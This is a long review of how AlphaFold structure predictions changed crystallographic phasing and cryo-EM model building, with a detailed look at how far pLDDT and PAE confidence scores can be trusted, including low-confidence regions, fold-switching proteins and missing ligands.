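Some *E. coli* bacteria inject a toxin called Tle3 into competing bacteria and make a protein, Tli3, that protects them from it. A group in Marseille crystallized the two proteins together, using a strain associated with Crohn's disease. The crystals diffracted to only 3.6 Å, and the repeating unit was large enough to hold between four and eight copies of the pair. Selenium phasing and molecular replacement both failed, and the group abandoned the project for six years (Le, Kellenberger and colleagues, 2023, *Activity and Crystal Structure of the Adherent-Invasive Escherichia coli Tle3/Tli3…*).

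After the release of AlphaFold2, the group predicted each protein separately and removed the poorly predicted loops. The first search found four copies of the toxin. After refinement, a second search found three more. With those seven fixed in place, the group searched for the smaller protein, Tli3, and found two copies. These showed how the two proteins fit together, so the group could add Tli3 to the other toxin molecules. Further rebuilding revealed an eighth pair, and the final R-free was 0.268.

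The number of copies helps explain why the earlier attempts failed. In a crystal with eight pairs, even a perfect model of one pair accounts for only an eighth of the scattering, so placing the first copy gives a 64th of the LLG that a complete model would. An LLG that small leaves little room for errors in the model. Tli3 also has a fold unlike any in the PDB, so no experimental structure would have been a good model for it.

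When Le and colleagues used AlphaFold-Multimer to predict the pair's structure, it placed Tli3 about 5 Å too far out of the toxin's active site. The crystal structure shows a loop of Tli3 reaching deep into that site, which explains how Tli3 blocks the enzyme.

Other groups also report solving structures with predictions after other methods failed. In *AlphaFold-assisted structure determination of a bacterial protein of unknown function* (2024), the selenium-labelled crystals did not diffract and soaking in salts gave no usable signal, but a trimmed and divided prediction gave solutions for all three crystal forms. In *Crystal structure of the monocupin ring-cleaving dioxygenase 5-nitrosalicylate 1,2-dioxygenase from Bradyrhizobium sp* (2023), models built from related structures had failed, but the AlphaFold2 model worked. Such reports can't show how often a prediction will work, because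 groups that fail to solve a structure usually have nothing to publish.

### Tests on structures from experimental phasing

A fairer test is to count the failures among all structures of a certain kind. Structures solved by experimental phasing are the most demanding test, because laboratories usually choose that method when they expect molecular replacement to fail. In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023) used all 215 distinct protein structures that the PDB released between December 2021 and June 2022 and that laboratories had solved by single-wavelength anomalous diffraction (SAD), now the most common form of experimental phasing. All of them postdated AlphaFold2's training data. They discarded the phasing signal and had software try to solve each structure again from the sequence and the diffraction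 data.

The software placed the model in 208 of the 215 crystals. In 187 (87% of the 215), it then produced a good map, defined as one with a correlation of at least 0.5 with the map of the published structure. The median LLG for these successes was about 1,000. An earlier large test using related structures from the PDB had a median of 270, though on different crystals.

Most of the 28 failures were predictions with low confidence scores. On average, only 50% of their residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more, compared with 90% for the successes. Even after the worst parts were removed, their average r.m.s.d. was 2.8 Å, compared with 1.2 Å for the successes. A laboratory can therefore estimate from the prediction, before growing a crystal, whether it is likely to need experimental phasing.

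Terwilliger and colleagues also fed each rebuilt model back to AlphaFold2 as a template and used the improved prediction in the next round of building. This reduced the median error of the predictions from 1.0 Å to 0.7 Å. The experimental models improved less. Their average R-free fell only from 0.33 to 0.31, probably because the standard rebuilding software had already made most of the possible corrections in the first round.

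In a larger test on 406 SAD structures deposited between July 2022 and October 2023, Keegan and colleagues solved 349 (86%) directly, with little or no editing of the prediction. Elsewhere they give the figure as 356, which fits better with the 50 structures they then treated as unsolved. Their 86% is close to Terwilliger and colleagues' 87%, but the standards differ. Keegan and colleagues accepted a map correlation of 0.25, which indicates a correct placement but not necessarily a map good enough to build most of the structure.

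They then worked on the 50 remaining crystals by hand and solved 38, mainly by splitting the predictions. Four needed a model from ESMFold, a rival program that does not use an alignment of related sequences, and three needed a prediction of several chains together. Another four could be solved only with an older technique that searches with short standard helices. In total, they solved 394 of the 406 crystals, leaving 12 (3%) unsolved.

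Seven of those 12 contained coiled coils, long helices wound around one another, compared with only 12% of the easily solved set. McCoy and colleagues had already tested the 2020 CASP models, which solved 31 of 34 crystals, and found that long helices caused most of the trouble. AlphaFold2 tends to predict them slightly too straight. The error hardly matters over a few residues, but along a helix of 75 or 90 Å it builds up until the model can fit only one end of the helix at a time. The regular repeats of a coiled coil also distort the diffraction pattern in ways that interfere with the search.

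A shortage of related sequences mattered less than Keegan and colleagues expected. With ColabFold, eight of the 12 failures had alignments shallower than the depth often quoted as necessary, but so did more than a third of the structures that were easy to solve. Some failures had little to do with the prediction. Five of the 12 crystals had defects in molecular packing and three diffracted no better than 3 Å, and even a perfect model may fail on such crystals. AlphaFold 3, released as the study was ending, solved one more of the 12.

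Some of the SAD structures were easier to solve than the choice of method suggests. Keegan and colleagues found that structures already in the PDB could have solved 145 of the 406. The other 261 needed a prediction, at least by this check. The easier cases do not explain the result, because even if all the crystals that failed at the first attempt were among those 261, predictions would still have solved about four fifths of the group directly, and no more than 5% would have remained unsolved at the end.

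Both tests also have a bias in the other direction that is harder to correct, because every crystal came from a project that had succeeded. SAD also requires careful measurement of very small differences between spots. The tests could not include crystals like those of Tle3 and Tli3, where experimental phasing had failed, until someone solved them. The results therefore show that predictions can replace experimental phasing in most cases where it works, but give little idea of how many abandoned datasets researchers could solve with a prediction.

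### What changed in practice

Hill and Stein looked for the effect in 46,570 crystal structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. For each one, they found the most similar sequence among the structures already public. Before July 2021, crystallographers used molecular replacement for just under half of the proteins with no detectable relative. Their starting models were presumably fragments such as helices, or relatives too distant for a sequence comparison to find. After AlphaFold's release, the use of molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points for these proteins, by 12 points for proteins whose closest relative shared up to a third of their sequence, and by 5 to 7 points for those with closer relatives, where it had already been above 90%.

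The smaller rises may include a general drift towards molecular replacement unrelated to AlphaFold. If the same drift affected proteins without relatives, AlphaFold would account for perhaps 14 to 16 of the 21 points. But 21 points is an average over the period after the release, and the change was larger by the end. The gap in the use of molecular replacement between proteins with and without a relative sharing at least 30% of their sequence began to close only after the release, falling from about 40 points to under 10.

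The PDB also asks depositors which starting model they used, and about 90% of those who used molecular replacement answer. By early 2024, more than half of their structures without such a relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of those with one. This is the most direct evidence that predictions caused the change. Since most crystallized proteins have a relative, the two rates imply that roughly 15% of these structures started from AlphaFold, a little below the share of crystal structures whose papers cited AlphaFold2 in Sun and colleagues' count.

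Software made the switch easier. *Project automation in CCP4 Cloud* (2025) describes a standard workflow in which the user supplies diffraction data and a sequence, and the system makes the prediction, prunes it, converts the pLDDT values and runs Phaser. *Slice’N’Dice* (Simpkin, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) reports that molecular replacement accounted for 92.8% of the crystal structures deposited in the PDB between November 2023 and October 2024.

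Staff at the Photon Factory, a Japanese X-ray source, had expected to automate structure determination with a form of SAD that uses atoms naturally present in the protein. They now report in *Advances in macromolecular crystallography at the Photon Factory* (2025) that crystallographers use this method less because an AlphaFold model is usually enough. They still consider it useful alongside molecular replacement because it provides phases that do not depend on the prediction. Laboratories also use SAD to locate metal ions, which AlphaFold2 does not predict.

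Predictions also help laboratories decide which part of a protein to make before they try to crystallize it. Floppy ends often prevent crystallization, so laboratories need to know where the folded part starts and stops. *The impact of AlphaFold2 on experimental structure solution* (Edich, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a segment of about 200 residues in a coronavirus protein, which earlier work had judged to be mostly disordered. AlphaFold2 predicted a stable folded region of about 80 residues inside it, and an experimental structure later confirmed that the region folds. Edich and colleagues did not know whether the team behind that structure had used a prediction, so the case shows only what a laboratory could have learned from AlphaFold2.

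By 2026 a paper's methods section could mention a predicted starting model without discussing it. *Substrate recognition and cleavage by mucin degrading O-glycopeptidases from the gut microbe* reports nine crystal structures of bacterial enzymes and describes the phasing of all nine in one sentence, which names AlphaFold 3 and Phaser. In *Identification and characterisation of an elusive bacterial enzyme system for chloromethane dehalogenation*, also from 2026, the team used an AlphaFold 3 model only for the first crystal of the enzyme. For later crystals, soaked in other compounds, they used the structure they had just solved.

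## Predictions in cryo-electron microscopy and large assemblies, from 2021

Cryo-EM papers cite AlphaFold2 almost twice as often as crystallography papers do. Once researchers have a density map, they use the predictions to help work out where the atoms lie in it. Cryo-EM has no phase problem for AlphaFold to solve, because an electron microscope records images, which keep the phases.

### Why coarse maps are hard to read

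A density map is a three-dimensional grid showing how strongly the sample scatters electrons at each point. To build a model by hand, a researcher follows the backbone, which appears as a continuous tube, and looks for the bulges that side chains make. The order of large and small bulges shows which stretch of the sequence the tube contains. The researcher places those residues, works outwards in both directions and refines the result.

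How much of a protein chain can be traced directly in a map depends on the resolution. According to the review *Cryo-EM* (2026), helices become visible at about 7 Å, the extended strands that form sheets at about 4.5 Å, most side chains at about 3 Å and water molecules at about 2 Å. *Novel Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches for Ab Initio Structure Determination* notes that at 4 to 6 Å, a researcher may recognise the turns of a helix but not single strands or side chains. The researcher can then easily make mistakes such as tracing the chain backwards, jumping from one strand to its neighbour, or shifting the whole sequence by one residue along a correctly traced backbone. Another review, *Advancing structure modeling from cryo-EM maps with deep learning*, describes direct tracing as nearly impossible at resolutions worse than about 5 Å.

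Building an atomic model is slow even with a good map, and many maps never get one. Bansia and des Georges (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, counted 9,329 maps for 2024, of which 6,877 had a resolution of 4 Å or better. Only 5,791 had a matching atomic model in the PDB. They take the gap as a sign of how hard model building remains, though it may have several causes. A map's stated resolution describes its best-ordered regions, so a 3.5 Å map can contain whole domains that nobody could trace.

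### Starting from a prediction

The researcher first predicts the structure of each protein in the sample, or of each small group of proteins that bind one another. As in molecular replacement, the researcher then deletes the low-confidence residues and cuts the rest into domains. A program tries each domain as a rigid body in many positions and orientations and scores how well its calculated density overlaps the map.

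Researchers can fit a predicted domain into a map too coarse to trace because they need to find only six numbers, which describe the domain's position and orientation, to place a rigid domain of 200 residues, rather than the position of every residue. They then have to trust the prediction for everything finer than the domain's overall shape.

Rigid placement often fails when the prediction has its domains at the wrong angles. In *DMcloud*, Terashi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this as a frequent problem in maps at 5 to 10 Å, along with errors in flexible regions and in how chains pair up. Their program fits the structure locally instead of all at once. For proteins that switch between shapes, *Modeling cryo-EM structures in alternative states with AlphaFold2-based models and density-guided simulations* describes thinning out the alignment of related sequences so that AlphaFold2 produces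 a varied set of models, then running simulations in which the map's density pulls on the atoms.

After placing the pieces, the researcher reconnects them, lets the domains move about their hinges and rebuilds any parts that don't fit the map. The rebuilt model can also go back into AlphaFold as a template, as in the crystal tests by Terwilliger and colleagues. *Improved AlphaFold modeling with implicit experimental information* had already tested this cycle on cryo-EM maps in 2022 and found that it improved many of the predictions.

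A prediction can also make up for a specific defect in the data. Retriever is part of Commander, a large complex that sorts proteins inside cells. Retriever particles tended to lie the same way up in the ice, so the map was poorly resolved in one direction and its stated resolution of 4.3 Å was too optimistic. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that the AlphaFold model still agreed closely with the map and was easy to fit. The Retriever team went on to assemble the whole Commander complex from predicted and experimental structures.

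### Moving and correcting the model in ISOLDE

Researchers can do much of the moving and rebuilding in ISOLDE, an interactive program that simulates the model's physical behaviour inside the map. The user can drag a domain into place with the mouse while the rest of the chain adjusts. ISOLDE also adds restraints, which act like springs that pull the model back towards the predicted shape. Without them, a badly placed domain would crumple as each atom moved towards the nearest strong density.

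Oeffner and colleagues describe how AlphaFold's error estimates set these springs. The PAE between two residues determines how firmly ISOLDE holds the distance between them, and above 4 Å there is no spring. A residue's pLDDT determines how firmly ISOLDE restrains rotations about the bonds within it, and below 50 there is no restraint. In a protein with two domains on a hinge, each domain therefore keeps its shape while the hinge moves freely.

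The user still has to compare the model with the map. In the fly protein UNC-45, the side chains that Oeffner and colleagues had to correct included a leucine and a tryptophan that had pLDDT scores of 93.9 and 90.5 but were stacked against each other from the wrong side. The mistake was visible in the 3 Å map, though it would not have been at 6 Å. They fixed it by releasing the restraints there and rebuilding.

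### The human nuclear pore

The nuclear pore complex is the gate through which molecules pass between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell. The human version weighs about 120 megadaltons (MDa) and contains roughly 1,000 protein molecules of about 30 kinds. Its structured part, the scaffold, consists mainly of three stacked rings, each made of eight repeating segments called spokes. Floppy chains extend from the scaffold into the central channel.

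Before AlphaFold2, the best models of the human nuclear pore's scaffold included 16 of its proteins, with a combined weight of 35 MDa, or 46% of the scaffold. Many of the available structures had gaps, and some components had neither an experimental structure nor a relative close enough to model from. In *AI-based structure prediction empowers integrative structural analysis of human nuclear pores*, published in June 2022, Mosalaganti, Obarska-Kosinska and colleagues presented a model of more than 90% of the scaffold.

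Their maps came from cryo-electron tomography, in which the microscope images one patch of a sample from many angles and software combines the views into a three-dimensional picture. The image of a single pore is very noisy, so the software extracts, aligns and averages images of thousands of pores. Mosalaganti and colleagues extracted images of 7,711 pores from purified nuclear membranes and reached a resolution of about 12 Å for two of the rings. They kept an earlier 23 Å map for the third ring, and none of these maps is detailed enough to show a helix.

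The researchers downloaded nine of the proteins from the AlphaFold Database and used ColabFold to predict 15 combinations of proteins that bind one another. Control combinations, which should not bind specifically, received low confidence scores. AlphaFold did not produce a full-length model of NUP210, a long protein, that fitted the map well. RoseTTAFold did, and the researchers used its model as a guide for placing shorter AlphaFold pieces.

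To place a new component, they blurred its structure to 10–15 Å resolution and started the search from 100,000 random positions in the map of a ring segment. This typically gave 1,000 to 20,000 distinct fits. They accepted a position if its score stood out from the others by more than chance would explain. For components in the earlier model, they could lay the new prediction over the old position. This saved work, but a mistake in the old placement could have carried over.

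A program called Assembline then adjusted all the pieces at the same time. It rewarded agreement with the map, penalised overlaps, and kept the proteins out of the membrane except where they should touch it. It also required every flexible linker to be long enough to span the gap between the pieces it joins. The linkers of NUP93 in the inner ring are too short to reach the next spoke, so they must hold a single spoke together, while those of NUP35 connect neighbouring spokes.

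The finished model contains 25 proteins and accounts for 70 MDa. Mosalaganti and colleagues estimate the mass of the scaffold at 76 MDa and the whole pore at 119 MDa, so the model covers about 59% of the pore by mass. The missing parts include the flexible chains in the channel and several peripheral proteins.

Several kinds of evidence that had played no part in the predictions supported the model:

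- Unreleased crystal structures from companion papers agreed with the predictions for four human proteins and for fungal relatives of two more.
- The team determined the structure of NUP155 by cryo-EM. The prediction scored 91.6 out of 100 on the actual local distance difference test. The loops missing from the map were the ones with low pLDDT.
- No structure existed for ALADIN or NDC1. The predicted pair fitted in two places per spoke, which were also the only places where the map showed density crossing the membrane. In living cells, a chemical tag on ALADIN marked NDC1 and NUP35 as its most prominent neighbours.
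- The predictions assigned a ring of density inside the nuclear envelope to NUP210. When the team deleted the NUP210 gene from human cells, the ring disappeared from the map.

The gene deletion is the most convincing of these checks, because it directly tested the identity of a component. But they apply only to particular proteins and contacts, and the positions of the linkers and outer loops remain less certain. Neither program could model the membrane protein POM121 with confidence, and some of the predicted combinations conflicted with other data. Wu, a member of a second team that used AlphaFold on one of the pore's rings, told Google DeepMind (2022) that the program "can give you some very strange results", though a colleague said it had sped everything up significantly.

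Predicting the whole pore at once would have been impossible. It has 1,000 chains, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues put AlphaFold-Multimer's limit at about 20. *Frontiers in integrative structural modeling of macromolecular assemblies*, a 2025 review, still describes it as an open question whether prediction alone can solve very large assemblies, because graphics-processor memory is limited and training data are scarce.

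### Inside intact cells

Mosalaganti and colleagues also imaged pores inside whole human cells, which they froze and thinned with an ion beam to slices about 200 nanometres thick. They then averaged the pores they found. One set of cells yielded only 53 pores, and the archive entry, RCSB PDB's *Human nuclear pore complex (dilated)*, gives a resolution of 50 Å. At that resolution a single protein is an indistinct blob, so the team fitted ring segments from their existing model into the new map and refined their positions. The result shows that the pore is wider in these cells than in purified membranes, with its spokes further apart, but it is much weaker evidence about how proteins are arranged within each spoke.

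Smaller assemblies can give far sharper maps if the cell contains enough copies. *Cryo-EM* cites 4.2 Å for a mitochondrial enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, and nearly 2 Å for ribosomes, which make proteins. Finding the molecules is often the harder task, because cells are crowded and the images have little contrast. One method moves a template of the expected shape through the image and marks every good match. The review reports growing success with this method and with AlphaFold models, which can serve as templates when no one has measured the shape.

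### Automatic building with and without a prediction

*Automated model building and protein identification in cryo-EM maps* (Jamali, Käll and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModelAngelo, a program that builds a model without a predicted structure. One neural network marks the likely positions of the alpha carbons. A second adjusts these positions and estimates the probability of each of the 20 amino acids at each one, using the nearby density, the geometry of neighbouring residues and the sequences of the proteins in the sample. The program then matches these probabilities to the sequences and joins the residues into chains.

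On 177 structures unlike those in its training data, ModelAngelo built 77% of the residues, taking two minutes to an hour per structure. The missing residues were mostly in poor density. Jamali and colleagues suspect that many of the worst-resolved parts of the reference structures were domains docked as rigid bodies.

*Multimodal deep learning integration of cryo-EM and AlphaFold3* (Gyawali, Dhakal and Cheng, 2025) describes MICA, which docks domains predicted by AlphaFold 3, AlphaFold2's successor, into the map and gives both the map and the docked domains to one neural network. It then uses the predictions again to fill gaps. On two sets of 80 maps, MICA's average TM-scores were 0.92 and 0.88, compared with about 0.75 and 0.57 for ModelAngelo and about 0.89 and 0.85 for EModelX(+AF), which uses AlphaFold predictions only at the end.

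MICA outscores ModelAngelo mostly because its models are more complete. Among the residues that each program placed correctly in the first set, ModelAngelo identified the amino acid correctly 98% of the time, against 96% for MICA. A researcher who wants only what the map supports could reasonably prefer ModelAngelo's shorter model. The TM-score penalises ModelAngelo for leaving poor density empty, even where the reference structure may also be based on a docked model.

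Gyawali and colleagues also sorted the maps by the quality of the AlphaFold 3 prediction. MICA raised the average TM-score from 0.32 to 0.77 where the predictions were poor, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 where they were already good. The map therefore matters most when the prediction is wrong. The test sets excluded proteins similar to those used to train the three building programs, but apparently not those similar to AlphaFold 3's training proteins, which may have inflated MICA's scores. On 12 maps released in 2025, MICA averaged 0.93.

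Other programs are designed for coarser maps. EMBuild, which He, Lin and colleagues described in *Model building of protein complexes from intermediate-resolution cryo-EM maps* (2022), automatically assembles chains predicted by AlphaFold. *Computational Approaches for Protein–DNA/RNA Complex Modeling for Cryo‐EM Maps* (2026) compares ComplexModeler, which fits existing protein models, with CryoZeta, a neural network that builds the whole complex in one process.

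| Method | Starting point for proteins | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| ModelAngelo | Map and sequences | Local resolution of 3.5–4 Å |
| MICA | Map and AlphaFold 3 predictions | About 4 Å; gave good models for 4 of 8 maps at 4–6 Å |
| EMBuild | Map and AlphaFold chains | Tested on single-particle maps at 4–8 Å |
| CryoZeta | Map, without relying on a fitted template | About 8 Å, and about 3,000 residues and nucleotides |
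| ComplexModeler | Map and accurate structural models | Still useful at 10 Å or worse |
| Nuclear pore procedure | Map, predictions and an earlier model | Used at 12–23 Å, with extensive outside checks |

CryoZeta can build models from maps far too coarse for a person to trace a chain. At 8 Å, the side chains in its models presumably come from patterns learned in training, since the map contains no information about them.

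### Naming unknown proteins

Researchers who purify a complex directly from cells sometimes find density in the map that matches none of the proteins they expected. This happened with Mce1, which carries fatty molecules into mycobacteria. The map was clear enough to trace the unknown protein's backbone, and the team built it as a chain of alanine, an amino acid with a very small side chain. They then compared its shape with many structures in the AlphaFold Database and found a match, LucB. They checked the match by showing that LucB stays with the rest of the complex during purification. Kovalevskiy and colleagues note that such a search requires a large library of predictions.

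ModelAngelo identifies proteins by their side chains instead. Without being given the sequences, it estimates the probability of each amino acid at each position and compares these probabilities with every protein encoded by the organism's genome. A person usually chooses one amino acid at each position, and a few wrong choices can spoil the search. In 2026, *Exploration of a workflow for the classification and identification* applied the method to a mixture of proteins that had purified together, after sorting about three million particle images by appearance.

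Jamali and colleagues used the program ModelAngelo to identify six proteins that the original team could not identify in a light-harvesting complex from a red alga. They found six more in the cilia of a green alga, one of them from a fragment of 33 residues. AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of two of these proteins, FAP92 and FAP374, poorly, so a search by shape would probably have missed them, but the map was sharp enough to show their side chains.

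## Learning how far to trust a prediction, 2022 to 2025

Researchers who fit a prediction to diffraction data or a density map can see where it is wrong, but most users of the AlphaFold Database have only the confidence scores. In DeepMind's tests during development, pLDDT was as likely to be too low as too high, and it had a correlation of 0.76 with the score it estimates. Users still needed to know how many ångströms off a confident prediction could be, and which errors would not lower the score.

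### Checking predictions against density maps

The obvious check is to compare a prediction with the deposited structure of the same protein, but where the two differ, either could be wrong. Loops and side chains are often unclear in the electron density, and the crystallographer has to place them somewhere. CASP's organisers had therefore suggested that AlphaFold2 might be more accurate than such comparisons indicated, and possibly more accurate than the deposited models.

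In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing both models with density maps. They used 102 of the 215 crystals that the group had already solved again from predictions, selecting those whose rebuilt models had an R-free of 0.30 or better. The software had computed the maps from the diffraction data and AlphaFold predictions, without using the deposited structures, so any bias towards the starting model would favour the prediction.

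The deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. Some gap was inevitable, because crystallographers had fitted the deposited models to the same diffraction data. A protein also bends slightly where it presses against its neighbours in a crystal, and AlphaFold2 has no information about the crystal. A prediction could therefore match the map poorly and still be a fair model of the protein.

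As a baseline for judging AlphaFold's predictions, Terwilliger and colleagues compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures in which the same protein had formed two different crystal arrangements. The protein touches its neighbours at different points in each crystal, so the differences within a pair reflect both variation in its shape between crystals and ordinary experimental error. The predictions differed from crystal structures considerably more than the paired structures differed from each other, so they were not as good as experiments.

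| Difference from a crystal structure | Prediction | Second crystal of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median r.m.s.d. of alpha carbons | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| The same, after correcting for smooth distortion | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Typical error in the distance between atoms about 50 Å apart | 0.7 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains at least 1.5 Å out of place | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that the density clearly contradicts | 7% | 2% |

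This comparison may be slightly unfair to AlphaFold2. Crystallographers often use the structure from a protein's first crystal to solve the second, so arbitrary choices in unclear regions can carry over and make the two structures look more alike. But this is unlikely to explain a more than threefold difference in how often side chains conflict with the density.

Much of the extra backbone error is a gentle bend across the whole molecule, or a domain at a slightly wrong angle. Terwilliger and colleagues removed this error by smoothly warping each prediction towards the deposited model. The r.m.s.d. then fell to the level found between pairs of crystal structures, but the average correlation with the maps rose only to 0.67. Even before the correction, distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart were typically off by only 0.1 Å. Such a bend has little effect on pLDDT, because the underlying test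 compares only distances between atoms within 15 Å of each other, as *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains.

Terwilliger and colleagues tested the side chains separately by attaching each predicted side chain to the deposited backbone and checking it against the map. They left out residues with a pLDDT below 70 and those touching a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. In PDB entry 7vgm, the predicted side chain of one arginine was 3.9 Å from the deposited one. The density was 2.8 standard deviations above the map's average at the deposited atoms but only 0.1 above it at the predicted atoms. The 7% in the table includes only clear cases like this one, so the true rate of wrong side chains probably lies between 7% and 20%.

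The predictions were no more accurate for residues that matter to biologists than for the rest. The papers describing these structures mentioned 733 residues by name, and the predicted side chains of 53 of them, again 7%, conflicted with the density. AlphaFold2 relies on evolutionary patterns, and evolution constrains these residues, so they vary less between species. That leaves fewer of the paired changes that show which residues touch, which may be why AlphaFold2 did no better on them.

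Where the maps of crystal structures were clear, they supported the deposited model over the prediction by a wide margin. Deposited models do contain errors, and the maps could not settle every disagreement, but the predictions were not generally better. Standard geometry checks would not have revealed this, because they made the predictions look better. Only 0.2% of the predicted side chains had an unusual conformation, compared with 1.5% of the deposited ones.

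### Error at each level of confidence

Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each alpha carbon lay from its deposited position, and grouped the results by pLDDT.

| pLDDT of the residue | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| For comparison: second crystal of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

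Errors grow steadily as pLDDT falls, so the score is a useful guide to accuracy, but a high score does not guarantee that a prediction is correct. In AlphaFold2's prediction for PDB entry 7s5l, the backbone of six consecutive residues does not fit the experimental density, even though their pLDDT is above 90. Errors like this are far more common than they would be if errors followed a normal distribution. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore advise users to consider both the typical error and the chance of a very large one, since a single average would hide the second.

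Some of the large errors in the top band come from misplaced domains. The comparison superimposes whole chains, so many residues in a domain with the right shape but the wrong angle can count as errors. The PAE should indicate when a domain may be misplaced.

Whether an error matters depends on what the prediction is for. Researchers deciding where to cut a protein before crystallizing it need to know only which residues fold. Distantly related proteins often differ by 2 to 3 Å, so a median error of 1.1 Å may hardly affect a comparison between them. Kovalevskiy and colleagues write that molecular replacement typically works when the model's r.m.s.d. is below 1.5 Å.

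However, an error of 1.1 Å could spoil an attempt to work out which atoms of a protein touch a drug. Even the top confidence band, with a pLDDT above 90, is risky for this purpose. If 15 residues in that band line a pocket, on average one or two of them will be more than 2 Å out of place. Errors tend to cluster, so many pockets would have no errors that large and a few would be badly wrong.

The 102 proteins were also easier to predict than most. AlphaFold2 gave 86% of their residues a pLDDT above 90, compared with 73% in *E. coli* and only 36% in human proteins. In a larger DeepMind test on recent structures, the median r.m.s.d. was 2.3 Å, or 1.5 Å without the worst 5% of residues. The lower rows of the table are less certain than the top one because only 2% of the residues scored between 70 and 80 and another 2% scored below 70, compared with 42% below 70 in human proteins.

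### What low-scoring regions contain

A low score does not always mean disorder or a failed prediction, since some predictions are better than their scores. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, found that the coordinates themselves help to separate these cases. Their program counts how many atoms from elsewhere in the protein each residue touches, then looks for bond angles and backbone twists that real proteins rarely have. It sorts most residues with a pLDDT below 70 into three types:

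| Type | Contacts and geometry | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Near-predictive | Well packed, with normal geometry | The coordinates may be close to correct and are worth testing, but the region may fold only when it binds a partner |
| Pseudostructure | Few contacts, but mostly normal geometry; resembles loose helices or lone strands | The coordinates are not usable, though the region may be a signal peptide or rich in the amino acid proline |
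| Barbed wire | Almost no contacts; wide coils with impossible geometry | The region is probably disordered, and the coordinates mean nothing |

A signal peptide is a short segment that directs a new protein to its destination in or outside the cell. A rare fourth type of prediction, which Williams and colleagues call unphysical, has many contacts but impossible geometry, including places where the chain passes through itself.

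Williams and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold2 produces barbed wire when it makes no prediction and just strings residues together to fill a gap. If so, the impossible geometry is helpful because it shows where a prediction is missing. They warn against treating these coils as shapes that a disordered segment might take, since no protein could adopt them. Pseudostructure is harder to interpret. It could be a partial prediction or another kind of filler that looks more like a protein. In a preliminary test, nonsense sequences mostly came out as pseudostructure.

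The best examples of near-predictive regions come from eIF3, a large complex that helps cells start making proteins. AlphaFold2 gave low scores to its subunit E and very low scores to its subunit M, yet both predictions align well with a 3.0 Å cryo-EM structure. Williams and colleagues found 551 human predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 could be checked against an experimental structure that covered much of the low-scoring part. They describe several good matches but give no success rate, so users can't yet tell how often a near-predictive region is right. Experimental structures may be scarce because many of these regions fold only in the presence of a partner.

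Confidence scores alone do not separate the types well. Deleting everything below 70, the usual first step in molecular replacement, also removes the near-predictive regions. Lowering the cut-off to 50 still removes most barbed wire but leaves some pseudostructure. The database's viewer often draws pseudostructure with the same ribbons as real helices, so users could easily mistake it for a folded part of the protein.

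Williams and colleagues avoid calling any of these types "hallucinations". They consider structures that look plausible but have the wrong fold more dangerous, whether near-predictive or confidently predicted, because the error can't be seen by looking at them.

### Proteins with more than one shape

A high pLDDT applies only to the structure AlphaFold2 returns, and the protein may have others. The most extreme examples are fold-switching proteins, in which part of the chain can change from one arrangement of helices and strands to another, often when the protein binds something. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested predictions for 92 of these proteins. Laboratories had already measured both folds of each protein, and both were probably in AlphaFold2's training data. The researchers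 counted a protein as a success only if the predictions included both folds.

With standard settings for single chains, AlphaFold2 succeeded for 11 of the 92 proteins. Chakravarty and colleagues then added methods that make its output more varied. The best one, which succeeded for 18 proteins, splits the alignment into clusters of similar sequences and makes a separate prediction from each, because different clusters may favour different folds. All methods together, including AlphaFold 3, produced more than 280,000 models and succeeded for 32 proteins, or 35%.

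The confidence scores made it harder to find the right models. With the clustering method, about 30% of all models matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70% of the most confident models. A biologist who kept only the best-scoring models would therefore have discarded many correct ones. The scores were also no better than chance at identifying the more stable of the two folds.

Chakravarty and colleagues also tested seven fold switchers whose second fold became known only after AlphaFold2 was trained. They generated about 280,000 more models, which captured both folds of only one of the seven proteins. They conclude that AlphaFold2 had succeeded with some of the 92 by memorising structures. The seven proteins alone are weak evidence for this, because a method with a true success rate of 35% would succeed with one or none of the seven nearly a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence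 comes from some proteins for which AlphaFold2's predictions matched a structure in its training data even when the alignment pointed to a different one.

Fold switching is a severe test, and smaller movements may be easier to predict. *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*, by Agarwal and McShan, describes work in which AlphaFold2 produced known alternative shapes of transporters and receptors in cell membranes when given smaller random samples of the alignment. But few proteins have several solved shapes to test against. With standard settings, AlphaFold2 also misses the open, active form of SecA, a bacterial protein. *Dynamic Protein Structure Paradox*, a 2026 review, points out that even when AlphaFold2 finds two shapes, pLDDT is not calibrated to show how much time the protein spends in each.

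### Missing ligands and partners

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein without its ligands, the ions and small molecules that bind to it. Its training set contained both bound and unbound proteins, so a prediction may resemble either form, and according to Agarwal and McShan, neither pLDDT nor PAE shows which one. For many proteins, the two forms differ little. *AlphaFold2-Based Characterization of Apo and Holo Protein Structures and Conformational Ensembles* cites a comparison of 521 proteins with and without a ligand, in which most pairs did not differ significantly.

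One serious exception is PqqL, a bacterial enzyme that contains zinc. Its crystal structure is open and highly extended, but AlphaFold2 confidently predicts a different shape. Smaller errors can matter too. According to *DynamicBind*, a ligand copied from a crystal structure into a predicted pocket may collide with the protein.

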